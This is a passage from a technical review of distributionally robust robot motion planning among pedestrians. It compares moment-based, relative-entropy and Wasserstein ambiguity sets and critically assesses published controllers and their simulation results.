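The ellipses depend on where the robot will be, so the controller can't determine them before it has a plan. Ryu and Mehr therefore use the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling. The controller draws 400 sequences of velocity commands from a Gaussian and computes the path each would produce. It rejects any path that breaks the condition at any step. To save time, it checks only the person who poses the greatest risk at each step, because if the condition holds for that person, it holds for everyone else. It then selects the 40 remaining paths with the lowest cost, fits a new Gaussian to their commands and samples again. After five rounds, the robot carries out the first command of the best sequence and replans.

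Sometimes all 400 paths break the condition, especially in the first round. The controller then ranks them by a risk score,

Σₖ γᵏ maxᵢ [eᵢₖ + tr(ΣᵢₖEᵢₖ)/δ],

where i runs over the people, k over the steps, and γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. It fits the next Gaussian to the 40 sequences with the lowest scores, which steers the search towards safer plans.

This fallback helps the search but carries no guarantee. If the last round still contains no safe path, the published algorithm sends the robot the first command of the lowest-scoring plan, with no separate emergency stop. The terms in the score can also be negative, so ample clearance at many steps can offset a serious violation at one. Adding only the positive terms would avoid this.

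### Tests on recorded pedestrians

Ryu and Mehr simulated a robot among pedestrians from two filmed scenes, Hotel and ETH, with 300 runs in each. A 10-second stretch had 8 pedestrians in Hotel and 16 in ETH. The robot could move at up to 2 m/s and change direction instantly, and coming within 0.4 m of a pedestrian counted as a collision. The pedestrians followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the robot.

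In the table, "success" is the percentage of runs without a collision, whether or not the robot reached its goal. Positional cost is the squared distance to the goal, summed over time, so detours and waiting both increase it. Each cell shows the Hotel result first and the ETH result second.

| Planner | Success (%) | Closest distance (m) | Positional cost | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
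| Buffered Input Cell | 48.5 / 31.3 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 204 / 256 | 3 / 2 |
| CrowdNav | 92.6 / 91.3 | 1.88 / 1.59 | 618 / 599 | 59 / 60 |
| Exhaustive search | 96.6 / 91.9 | 1.25 / 1.00 | 241 / 233 | 274 / 455 |
| RSSAC, average cost | 99.3 / 99.3 | 0.95 / 1.09 | 196 / 170 | 24 / 37 |
| RSSAC, risk-averse | 97.3 / 99.3 | 0.96 / 1.06 | 242 / 195 | 23 / 36 |
| Robust, δ = 0.05 | 100 / 99.7 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 240 / 285 | 40 / 51 |
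| Robust, δ = 0.10 | 99.0 / 100 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 199 / 224 | 40 / 51 |
| Robust, δ = 0.15 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 185 / 202 | 40 / 51 |

Buffered Input Cell assumes that everyone helps avoid collisions, which replayed pedestrians can't do. CrowdNav, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, often failed to reach the goal. The exhaustive search compares 6,561 combinations of movements and is too slow for a robot that replans every 100 milliseconds. RSSAC penalises closeness to people, and its risk-averse version uses a measure called entropic risk to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The robust controller ran comfortably in real time on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card.

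Ryu and Mehr conclude that their controller is safer than the baselines. It clearly beats the first three, but its results are much closer to RSSAC's. If runs that began in a collision are excluded, the robust controller's success rates correspond to 0, 3 and 2 collisions in about 293 Hotel runs as δ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and to 1, 0 and 2 in about 297 ETH runs. RSSAC with average cost had two collisions in each scene. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the success rate doesn't rise steadily as the controller becomes more cautious.

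RSSAC with average cost is also an ordinary planner, with a safety margin added to its penalty for being close to people. At δ = 0.05, the robust controller's positional cost was 22% higher than RSSAC's in Hotel and 68% higher in ETH, although RSSAC kept further from people. At δ = 0.15, the robust controller's positional cost was 6% lower than RSSAC's in Hotel and 19% higher in ETH.

Lowering δ makes the controller more cautious, as expected. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.05 increased the closest distance by 34% in Hotel and 26% in ETH, and raised the positional cost by 29% and 41%, respectively. Ryu and Mehr saw the same pattern in 100 further Hotel runs with a fixed start and goal, whereas changing RSSAC's risk parameter had little effect. They regard δ as easy to interpret because it is a collision probability, but it is a poor predictor of the actual collision rate. With δ = 0.15, the robot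 collided in about 0.7% of runs, even though the limit applies separately to every person at every step.

None of these runs tests the controller's main purpose, because Ryu and Mehr did not deliberately introduce any forecast error and both scenes belong to the benchmark that *Trajectron++* used to evaluate the forecaster. They also did not run their own controller with Gaussian clearances, which would have separated the effect of the ambiguity set from the effects of the search method and the ellipses.

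### When the mean or covariance is wrong

The set allows for any error in the shape of the forecast, but it treats the estimated mean and covariance as exact. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) lists known moments as a restrictive assumption of moment-based bounds, and adds that the bounds can be too cautious even when the assumption holds.

Learned forecasts often have the wrong covariance. According to *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), Trajectron++ is overconfident because it does not account for measurement errors in its input positions. If the true standard deviation in the example is 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, the 1.26 m circle only guarantees a violation probability of at most 11%, not 5%. The margin added to cover non-Gaussian distributions can hide this error, since a position drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m would fall outside the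 circle only about once in 7,000 cases.

An error in the mean is more dangerous. Suppose the person's true mean position is 1.2 m closer to the robot than predicted, and the robot is as close as the 1.26 m circle allows. With a Gaussian spread of 0.2 m, the probability of a collision at that moment is about 29%. Replanning corrects many such errors before the person arrives, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the mean.

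Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, relax the assumption by allowing the mean and covariance to vary too. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimates and m is the true mean, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

(m − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (m − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E[(x − μ̂)(x − μ̂)ᵀ] ≼ γ₂ Σ̂.

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipse around the estimate. The second limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean to γ₂ times the estimated variance in every direction.

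With this set, Ryu and Mehr's condition becomes e + γ₂ tr(Σ̂E)/δ ≤ 0, so the radius grows by a factor of √γ₂. The value of γ₁ has no effect because the set's second condition already counts any shift in the mean as extra squared distance. At δ = 0.05, covering a true standard deviation of 0.3 m requires γ₂ = 2.25 and a radius of 1.90 m. Covering a 1.2 m error in the mean requires γ₂ = 37 and a radius of 7.7 m, because the set then also includes distributions with 37 times the estimated variance. If the designer trusts the covariance and doubts only the mean, they can instead add 1.2 m to the original circle's radius, which gives 2.46 m.

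Data can determine γ₁ and γ₂. Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that with M independent samples from a bounded region, γ₁ can shrink in proportion to 1/M, and the excess of γ₂ over 1 in proportion to 1/√M, while the set still contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. Halving that excess takes four times as much data. Delage also tested the set on 30 stocks against a method that treated past returns as the exact distribution, and the robust portfolio did better in 79% of 300 experiments. Ryu and Mehr's tests include no comparison of this kind.

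For a robot, the samples have to come from real people. Ryu and Mehr's controller gets its 30 trajectories from Trajectron++, so applying these rates to them would cover only the sampling error, which is less than 4 cm along each axis for the mean in the example. A designer could instead compare past forecasts with where people went.

Sampling error still matters when a plan meets its constraint with no margin. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) gives an example with a Gaussian chance constraint in which a planner treats an estimated mean as exact. The resulting plan violates the true constraint half the time, because the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Using more samples makes the violations smaller but does not make them less frequent. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental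 Uncertainty* (2025) corrects for this kind of error in moments estimated from a trajectory predictor's samples. In its driving examples, an older correction for the mean was so cautious that the planner found no feasible plan, but the planner did find one with a tighter correction.

### People with several possible paths

A single mean and covariance also describe some forecasts badly. Suppose a pedestrian will pass 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of a lamp post, with equal probability and a spread of 0.2 m around each path. The mean is at the lamp post, where the pedestrian will never be, and the variance across the path is 1.04 m². At δ = 0.05, the robust circle around the post needs a radius of 4.65 m. Using a separate set for each path would require two circles, each with a radius of 1.26 m.

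Ning, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, build such sets for a team of robots. Their algorithm sorts observed movements into groups, with the number of groups determined from the data, and builds a set of Delage and Ye's kind for each group. The probabilities of the groups can also vary, within a limit that shrinks as data accumulates. By their formula, with two groups and 95% confidence, each probability can differ from its estimate by up to 15 percentage points after 100 observations and up to 1.5 points after 10,000. A robot whose view is blocked can use what the others have learned.

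Ning and colleagues tested the method in simulation with randomly moving obstacles, not people. Their guarantee assumes that the distribution doesn't change over time and that the algorithm assigns every observation to the right group. They also assume that successive movements are independent, which is doubtful for pedestrians. If the errors at each step are independent and have the same spread, the total spread after ten steps is 3.2 times that of one step. If a person who has started to turn keeps turning, the errors all point the same way, and the total can be up to ten times the spread of one step.

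## What does a limit on relative entropy do to the robot's plan?

A moment-based set keeps the forecast's mean and covariance and discards everything else. Relative entropy, or KL divergence, lets a planner use the whole forecast and decide how far to trust it. For a distribution P and the forecast P̂, it is

D(P‖P̂) = Σ P(ξ) log( P(ξ) / P̂(ξ) ),

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all outcomes ξ. (For continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.) D is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and P̂ changes its value. The ambiguity set, called a KL ball, contains every distribution with D(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ.

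In the junction example, the forecast gives a 5% probability that the other driver will not yield, crossing costs 100 if that happens, and waiting always costs 8. A KL ball with ρ = 0.02 includes probabilities of not yielding up to 9.9%. The worst-case expected cost of crossing is then 9.9, so the car waits. It would cross if ρ were below 0.008.

### Replacing the worst case with an exponential average

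A KL ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a planner can't check them one by one. It doesn't need to, because

max over P in the ball of E_P[J] = min over θ > 0 of { (1/θ) log E_P̂[exp(θJ)] + ρ/θ }.

Computing the right-hand side requires only the forecast and a search over one number, θ. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) established this result for control problems in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*. They built on a known relation in probability theory between relative entropy and exponential averages.

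Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof. Suppose the imaginary opponent has no limit to obey but pays a price of 1/θ for each unit of relative entropy. The opponent then maximises E_P[J] − D(P‖P̂)/θ. Define a tilted forecast, which raises the probability of costly outcomes:

P_θ(ξ) = P̂(ξ) exp(θJ(ξ)) / E_P̂[exp(θJ)].

With this definition, the opponent's objective becomes

E_P[J] − D(P‖P̂)/θ = (1/θ) log E_P̂[exp(θJ)] − D(P‖P_θ)/θ.

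The last term is zero when P = P_θ and lowers the total otherwise. The tilted forecast is therefore the opponent's best choice, and the most the opponent can gain is (1/θ) log E_P̂[exp(θJ)]. Since D is at most ρ inside the ball, adding ρ/θ gives an upper bound on the expected cost there. This is true for every θ, so the lowest of these bounds also holds. Because relative entropy is convex in P and the forecast lies strictly inside the ball, a standard theorem of constrained optimisation guarantees that some penalty weight 1/θ makes the bound equal to the worst expected cost in the ball.

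At the junction with ρ = 0.02, the minimum is at θ = 0.0074, and the formula gives 9.9, as the direct calculation did.

CVaR covers distributions that multiply forecast probabilities by at most 1/δ. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* that all of these lie within a relative entropy of log(1/δ) of the forecast. A planner that uses this value as the radius ρ is therefore at least as cautious as one that minimises CVaR. For δ = 0.05, the radius is 3.0, which is just large enough to include a driver at the junction who is certain not to yield.

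If the cost is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the answer takes one line. The exponential average satisfies log E[exp(θJ)] = θm + θ²s²/2, so the planner has to minimise

m + θs²/2 + ρ/θ.

The minimum is at θ = √(2ρ)/s, and the worst expected cost is

m + s√(2ρ).

The worst distribution is the same bell curve, shifted √(2ρ) standard deviations towards higher cost, where ρ is the radius. A radius of 0.5 shifts it by one standard deviation, a radius of 2 by two, and a radius of 4.5 by three. To halve the resulting margin, a designer has to cut ρ to a quarter of its value.

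### Setting θ by hand

Without the term ρ/θ, the formula is the entropic risk of the cost:

R_θ(J) = (1/θ) log E_P̂[exp(θJ)].

For small θ, this measure is close to the expected cost plus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, it approaches the cost of the worst outcome the forecast allows. Control engineers have used it since the 1970s, and the designer usually picks θ in advance.

*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) introduced RSSAC, the crowd controller that Ryu and Mehr later used as a baseline. RSSAC draws 30 possible futures for each person from Trajectron++ and computes the cost J of its current plan in each. It then looks for the one brief change of command that would lower the entropic risk fastest, weighting each future in proportion to exp(θJ) so that the futures with the highest cost dominate.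 The plan covers 4.8 seconds, and the robot replans every 0.1 seconds.

A test compared θ = 0 with θ = 1 in 100 runs on each of three recorded scenes, where the pedestrians could not react to the robot. The higher value reduced the standard deviation of the robot's closest distance to a person by 11% in ETH, 12% in HOTEL and 24% in UNIV. But in UNIV, where 36 to 54 people were in view at once, the cautious robot (θ = 1) could not get near its goal.

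In a simulated crossing with one pedestrian, a higher θ made the robot more likely to give way. A higher or wider collision penalty also increased the closest distance but had no consistent effect on yielding. Nishimura and colleagues then tested a physical robot among five people, with five runs per setting. When the forecasts did not account for the robot's own plans, it was too cautious at θ = 1 and unsafe at θ = 0. It had no collisions once the forecasts accounted for those plans.

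The Gaussian formula suggests why a single θ can fail in a dense crowd. Solving θ = √(2ρ)/s for the radius gives ρ = θ²s²/2, so a planner with a fixed θ guards against a set whose radius grows with the square of the cost's spread, s. A crowd may double that spread, which would quadruple the radius even if the forecaster is no less reliable there.

The effect of a fixed θ also depends on the units of cost. At the junction, θ = 0.005 gives an entropic risk of 6.4 for crossing and 8 for waiting, so the car crosses. If the designer doubles both penalties, the trade-off is the same, but the risk becomes 16.5 for crossing and 16 for waiting, so the car waits. Doubling the penalties would not change the choice of a planner with a fixed ρ.

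### Choosing θ from the radius

In RAT iLQR, Nishimura and colleagues reversed the procedure. The designer sets ρ, and the controller solves for θ in every planning cycle. An inner planner finds good controls for a given θ, and an outer search looks for the θ that minimizes the sum of entropic risk and ρ/θ.

The inner planner starts from a trial sequence of commands and the path they would produce. Near that path, it approximates the robot's motion by linear equations and the cost by a quadratic. It then works backwards from the final step, computing the best command at each step given what follows. The resulting plan includes feedback rules for correcting the robot's speed and turning if the robot or the pedestrian departs from the expected path. The planner repeats this process until the commands stop changing.

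If θ is too large, the calculation breaks down. Suppose the remaining cost rises as Sw²/2, where w is the pedestrian's random deviation, with variance W. Then

E[exp(θSw²/2)] = 1/√(1 − θSW),

which becomes infinite when θ reaches 1/(SW). Beyond that point, the exponential grows faster than the tails of the Gaussian shrink. Every plan then has infinite risk, and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. Control theorists call this "neurotic breakdown". The threshold depends on the robot's situation, so a θ that works in one place can be unusable in another.

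The outer search has to stay below this threshold, whose value is not known in advance. It uses the cross-entropy method, like Ryu and Mehr's controller, but samples values of θ instead of command sequences. It tries ten values per round for five rounds, discards those that break down and keeps the best three. If too many values break down in the first round, it halves the mean and spread of its sampling distribution and tries again.

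The theorem's exact bound does not carry over to the robot because the inner planner uses approximations and finds only a locally best plan. The theorem also bounds an expected cost that includes a proximity penalty, which does not imply a limit on the probability of collision. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) instead applies a KL ball to the obstacle-avoidance constraint itself, though its experiments use randomly moving obstacles rather than people.

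### The simulated pedestrian

In RAT iLQR's pedestrian test, the Gaussian forecast has the person walking straight ahead at 1 m/s. To set the limit ρ, Nishimura and colleagues drew samples from the true mixture distribution and estimated its relative entropy with respect to the forecast. The estimate was 32.02.

A radius of 32.02 is large. Over the two-second plan, the forecast's standard deviation grows to 0.2 m along each axis. By the Gaussian formula, the ball includes distributions in which the pedestrian's average final position is 0.2 × √(2 × 32.02) = 1.6 m from the prediction.

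| Planner | Distribution used | Collisions in 30 runs | Average closest distance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT iLQR, ρ = 32.02 | Gaussian forecast | 0 | 1.26 m | 0.27 s |
| Same planner, ρ = 0 | Gaussian forecast | 1 | 0.94 m | 0.01 s |
| PETS | true distribution | 4 | 0.87 m | 0.67 s |

PETS's lack of feedback and harder search probably explain its collisions. For a 20-step plan with two commands per step, PETS must choose 40 numbers, and it tried 25 sequences per round, whereas RAT iLQR's outer search looks for one number. These differences can matter more than the choice of distribution, so the gap between RAT iLQR and PETS is little evidence of the value of robustness.

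The comparison with ρ = 0 is fairer because both versions use the same inner planner. The 0.32 m difference in closest distance is about 2.2 standard errors and probably real. However, the RSSAC study had already shown that a larger collision penalty also increases the distance, and Nishimura and colleagues did not run the ρ = 0 planner with a larger penalty. The test therefore does not establish whether the KL ball does better than a simpler safety margin.

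Another experiment compared choosing θ automatically with using the largest θ that did not cause a breakdown. It used three true distributions with increasing relative entropy from the forecast, each with a matching ρ. The robot had no collisions with either planner. The tracking error is the robot's average distance from its intended path.

| ρ | Tracking error, RAT iLQR | Tracking error, largest θ | Reduction |
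|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 0.22 m | 0.36 m | 39% |
| 7.78 | 0.25 m | 0.38 m | 34% |
| 32.02 | 0.32 m | 0.38 m | 16% |

The advantage shrinks because a larger radius requires a larger θ. The θ that RAT iLQR chose averaged 66% of the maximum at the smallest radius and 93% at the largest. The errors varied widely between and within runs, with standard deviations above the averages, so the 16% reduction in particular could be noise. The largest workable θ is also a weak baseline, because a designer who set θ by hand would try moderate values, which the experiment doesn't include.

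RAT iLQR took 0.27 seconds to compute each plan, too slow for its 0.1-second time step. Each plan takes at least 51 runs of the inner planner, 50 for the search and one with the final θ. Nishimura and colleagues expected tuning and better parallel code to speed this up. They left the harder problem of estimating ρ while the robot drives, without access to the true distribution, to future work.

### What has changed since

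RAT iLQR sets one limit for the whole plan, and the imaginary opponent can use all of it in a single time step. Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023) argue in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty* that this makes a controller too cautious. In their example, an aircraft's controller has to prepare for an unrealistically strong gust at a single moment. They instead give each time step its own limit, so θ varies over the plan.

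In the pedestrian test, a single limit of 32.02 lets the opponent shift the pedestrian's average position by 0.8 m in the first half second. A limit of 1.6 on each of the 20 steps reduces this to at most 0.4 m. After two seconds, both versions allow a shift of 1.6 m.

Fochesato and colleagues extended the step-by-step version to robots with noisy sensors. They proved that the best controller is still a linear function of the measurements and that the worst distribution is still Gaussian, which keeps the amount of computation small. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) also covers KL sets. All of this theory assumes linear motion and quadratic costs, so it does not directly handle a collision penalty that rises sharply near a person.

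Recent progress on nonlinear motion has come from spacecraft guidance. Wolf and McMahon (2026), in *Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints for Robust Planning in Nonlinear Systems*, use a KL ball around a Gaussian to bound the probability of a dangerous event. They compute the radius from the error made by simplifying the equations of motion. *Approximate Relative Entropy Constraints for Nonlinear Covariance Steering Under Distribution Ambiguity* (2026) also lets the controller steer to keep that error small. Neither method transfers easily to pedestrians, because nobody has exact equations of human motion to compare with the simplified ones. For people, the radius has to come from data, as in Börve and colleagues' model of a driver's decisions.

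Planning around people still often relies on a θ set by hand. In *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control for Interaction-Aware Planning*, Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) simulated a robot meeting a person in a corridor. The person heads for the middle or either side, with probabilities that depend on where the robot is. At first, raising θ made the robot keep farther from the person and deviate more from its target speed, but at very high values of θ the deviation fell again. They attribute the fall to the planner's short horizon. They report that the robot's behaviour is highly sensitive to θ and plan to study how to adjust θ automatically.

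Speed also remains a problem. When the planner considered the person's choices over five steps, it took 8.8 seconds per plan on average and 44 seconds at worst. With only two steps and looser settings, the average fell to 0.09 seconds and the driving was similar, though plans occasionally took up to 0.24 seconds. These times are for a version that assumes the person will cooperate. On identical test problems, the cautious version took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

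### Behaviour the forecast rules out

Like CVaR, a KL ball of any radius makes no allowance for events to which the forecast gives zero probability, because tilting only multiplies the forecast's probabilities, which leaves a zero unchanged. Petersen defines the relative entropy as infinite for any distribution that gives such an event a positive probability. The table gives the highest collision probability that a KL ball allows.

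| Probability in the forecast | Highest with ρ = 0.02 | Highest with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9% | 24% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.000001% | 0.18% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relative entropy ball allows rare events to become many times more likely than forecast, which is useful because Cheng and colleagues found that forecasters estimate their probabilities badly. The planner can only account for an event this way if its forecast probability is above zero, but even one in a hundred million is enough.

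A Gaussian forecast never assigns zero probability, so RAT iLQR avoids the problem in principle. But shifting a Gaussian by k standard deviations gives a relative entropy of k²/2, so covering large prediction errors requires a large radius. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m, the ball needs a radius of 50 to include a distribution in which the pedestrian's average position is 2 m from the prediction.

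Models with a short list of behaviours are more exposed to behaviour they leave out. However large θ is, the worst case that Wang and colleagues' robot plans for is one of the three destinations in its model, so it makes no allowance for a person who stops to tie a shoelace.

Forecasts made of samples have the same weakness. A KL ball around 30 sampled trajectories contains only reweighted versions of those 30. If the forecaster gives a turn a probability of 2%, there is a 55% chance that none of the samples includes a turn. The planner then treats the turn as impossible until it draws new samples. If the possible positions are continuous, the true distribution is never inside such a ball.

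A designer can remove the zeros from the forecast by mixing in a small share of a much broader distribution. If the share is 1%, the broad distribution has a relative entropy of at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 from the mixture, so a ball of that radius includes it. This works only if the broad distribution covers the behaviour missing from the forecast, and the larger radius also admits many distributions that are needlessly pessimistic. Beklaryan and colleagues object that existing risk-aware planners like theirs remain tied to the distributions that generated their samples. They use Wasserstein distance instead, so that the samples themselves can move in the worst case.

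## How does Wasserstein distance turn forecast error into extra clearance?

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. An ambiguity set based on it can therefore include positions that none of the forecast's samples reached. The 1-Wasserstein distance is

W₁(P, P̂) = min E[‖ξ − ξ̂‖],

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing positions ξ from P with positions ξ̂ from the forecast. The ambiguity set, called a Wasserstein ball, contains every distribution with W₁(P, P̂) ≤ ρ, and ρ is now a length in metres. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, describe the radius as a budget for moving probability. With ρ = 5 cm, the imaginary opponent can move the whole forecast by 5 cm, 5% of it by 1 m, or 1% of it by 5 m.

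In the example of the robot passing a pedestrian, the forecast gave a turn a probability of 2%, but the true probability was 6%. If the turning position is 1.4 m from the straight-on position, the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and the true distribution is 0.04 × 1.4 = 0.056 m. If the forecast had given the turn zero probability and added that 2% to walking straight, the distance would be 0.084 m, whereas the relative entropy would be infinite.

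Some planners use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the squared distances and then takes the square root. Moving a share s of the forecast by a distance a gives a 1-Wasserstein distance of s × a and a 2-Wasserstein distance of √s × a. If 1% of the forecast moves 5 m, these are 5 cm and 50 cm, so the 2-Wasserstein distance allows a smaller share of the forecast to move that far at the same radius.

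Neither version requires a larger radius when the forecaster is overconfident. To include a Gaussian forecast shifted by 2 m, the Wasserstein radius must be 2 m whatever the forecast's spread, whereas the required KL radius rises from 50 to 200 when the standard deviation halves from 0.2 m to 0.1 m.

### Hakobyan and Yang's controllers

Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, put a 1-Wasserstein ball around forecasts of moving cars. They predict each car's velocity with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to the last 20 observations and gives each prediction a mean and a spread. The predictions are good while the car drives steadily but poor when it turns suddenly.

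The exact planning problem is costly because the planner has to find the worst distribution in an infinite family for every car and every future step, while it is still searching for a plan. Hakobyan and Yang replace this search with an upper bound on the worst-case CVaR, the lowest value of

z + (1/δ) [λρ + (s₁ + … + s_N)/N].

Here z is a threshold for the loss, sᵢ is the amount by which the loss in sample i exceeds it, and λ limits how fast the loss can rise as probability moves. The problem is now finite, but with 50 samples, two rectangular cars and five future steps, it adds about 2,500 unknowns to each plan. It is also non-convex, so the solver may find only a locally best plan.

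In a simulated lap of a track, a planner that used the samples without a set hit the first car when that car turned abruptly. The robust planner finished the lap at all three radii tested. Increasing the radius by 38%, from the smallest to the largest, raised its accumulated cost by 43%. Each plan took almost 0.7 seconds to compute, and the time step was 0.01 seconds, so the planner would have to be more than 60 times faster to run in real time. Hakobyan and Yang see potential for such use.

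The radius in this controller is also hard to interpret. The ball surrounds the equations of the car's edges, and a small error in an edge's angle matters more the further the robot is from the map's origin. By the paper's formula, a radius of 5 × 10⁻⁵ can add 5 cm to the risk when the robot is 50 m from the origin, but only 1.4 mm at the origin.

Hakobyan and Yang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Map for Learning-Based Motion Planning and Control*, moved the heavy computation offline. They used a 2-Wasserstein ball around the Gaussian forecast and bounded the worst-case CVaR with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. They solved it for 500,000 combinations of robot position and forecast, and trained a neural network to reproduce the answers. The planner uses the network while the robot drives. In a check on random cases, the network classified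 between 0.08% and 0.4% of them as safe when the original program classified them as unsafe. The bound no longer protects the robot in such cases.

Hakobyan and Yang tested this controller on a simulated service robot in a restaurant, with five fixed and three moving obstacles. The moving obstacles were circles that could stand for robots or people, and their motion did not come from recordings of people. Hakobyan and Yang added small random errors to the forecasts. They counted a collision if any position the robot planned, up to a second ahead, would have overlapped an obstacle's actual position. Some of these would not have become physical collisions, because the robot replans every 0.1 seconds.

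| Controller | Collision rate | Accumulated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 100% | 1.2 |
| CVaR from 100 samples | 5.6% | 3.7 |
| Robust, ρ = 10⁻⁵ | 3.4% | 5.7 |
| Robust, ρ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 18.4 |
| Robust, ρ = 10⁻² | 0.1% | 30.7 |

All five controllers took 63 to 75 seconds of computing for the whole trip, so the network kept the computing time for robustness low. But the two smallest radii are too small to explain the results. With lengths in metres and δ = 0.05, a radius of 10⁻⁴ lets the opponent move the worst 5% of the forecast by less than half a millimetre.

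One likely reason is that the semidefinite program allows every distribution whose mean and covariance match those of some member of the ball, so even at ρ = 0 it protects against the whole moment-based set. That could explain why the smallest radius already did better than ordinary CVaR, but not why the cost more than tripled as the radius increased from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

### From radius to margin

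Beklaryan and colleagues avoid the search for a worst distribution altogether. Their bound follows from a simple geometric fact: if an obstacle moves by some distance, its clearance from the robot changes by at most that distance. Pair each forecast position ξ̂ with a true position ξ in the cheapest way, and let Ẑ and Z be the corresponding losses. Then

Z ≤ Ẑ + ‖ξ − ξ̂‖.

For obstacles that can turn as well as move, they add a rotation term to the distance, scaled by the obstacle's size.

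In the worst-case form of CVaR, the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight w of at most 1/δ. Applying these weights to both sides gives

CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ CVaR_δ(Ẑ) + max E[w‖ξ − ξ̂‖] ≤ CVaR_δ(Ẑ) + ρ/δ.

The last step holds because the average distance is at most ρ and no weight exceeds 1/δ. The planner only has to compute the forecast's CVaR and add a constant.

With δ = 0.05, a radius of 1 cm adds 20 cm of clearance. The radius is multiplied by 20 because the opponent can move the worst 5% of outcomes 20 cm towards the robot and leave the rest in place, which is an average movement of 1 cm over all outcomes. For a planner that limits the expected loss instead, Kuhn and colleagues give a bound that adds only the radius itself, 1 cm, for this loss.

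For the 2-Wasserstein distance, the correction is ρ/√δ. The table shows the clearance that a 1 cm radius adds under each version.

| δ | 1-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 0.05 | 20 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 0.01 | 1 m | 10 cm |
| 0.001 | 10 m | 32 cm |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 km | 100 m |

The smaller corrections in the second column do not give the same protection as those in the first, because the two balls contain different distributions and a designer has to choose each radius separately. Both corrections become useless at the 10⁻⁸ limit that Cheng and colleagues proposed for machines.

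*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives conditions on the loss under which the worst-case CVaR equals the bound. Even then, the worst-case CVaR can be far from the true CVaR. In the pedestrian example, the forecast's CVaR was 0.04 m and the true CVaR was 0.40 m. A radius of 0.056 m is just large enough to include the true distribution, but it adds 1.12 m to the forecast's CVaR. The planner would therefore require 1.16 m of extra clearance when 0.40 m would have been enough.

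### Tests with vehicles and drones

The controller, DR²-MPPI, adds this correction to a sampling method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). In each planning cycle of the ground-vehicle test, it draws 1,200 random variations of the current command sequence and simulates the resulting paths. At every step of each path, it computes the bound for each obstacle and takes the largest. If that value is above zero, it adds 100 times the value to the path's cost. The next plan is a weighted average of all the sequences, with far more weight on those that produced low-cost paths.

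The required clearance is therefore not a hard limit, and a path can violate it if doing so lowers its other penalties enough. The controller also does not recheck the averaged plan. Planning took 19 milliseconds, within the 40-millisecond time step and about the same as without the correction.

None of the tests involved people. In the first simulation, a small vehicle drove through a roundabout among other vehicles that followed prerecorded paths. In the second, a Crazyflie, a miniature quadrotor, flew a figure of eight among two other drones. The controllers reused each forecast for 0.4 seconds in the roundabout and 0.3 seconds in the air, so the forecasts became outdated as the obstacles kept moving. Beklaryan and colleagues tried a range of values for ρ and chose 0.094 m for the roundabout and 0.0015 m for the drones. With δ = 0.05, these radii give margins of 1.88 m and 3 cm.

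The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that had a collision, and the average cost of the successful runs. DRA-MPPI estimates collision probabilities from the forecast, and RA-MPPI uses the forecast's CVaR.

| Controller | Roundabout collisions | Roundabout cost | Drone collisions | Drone cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MPPI | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| DRA-MPPI | 24 | 6.07 | 95 | 1,190 |
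| RA-MPPI, no margin | 52 | 6.66 | 47 | 1,301 |
| RA-MPPI, same margin as DR²-MPPI | 0 | 9.95 | 2 | 2,044 |
| DR²-MPPI, ρ = 0 | 67 | 6.81 | 37 | 1,410 |
| DR²-MPPI, chosen ρ | 0 | 7.29 | 1 | 1,721 |

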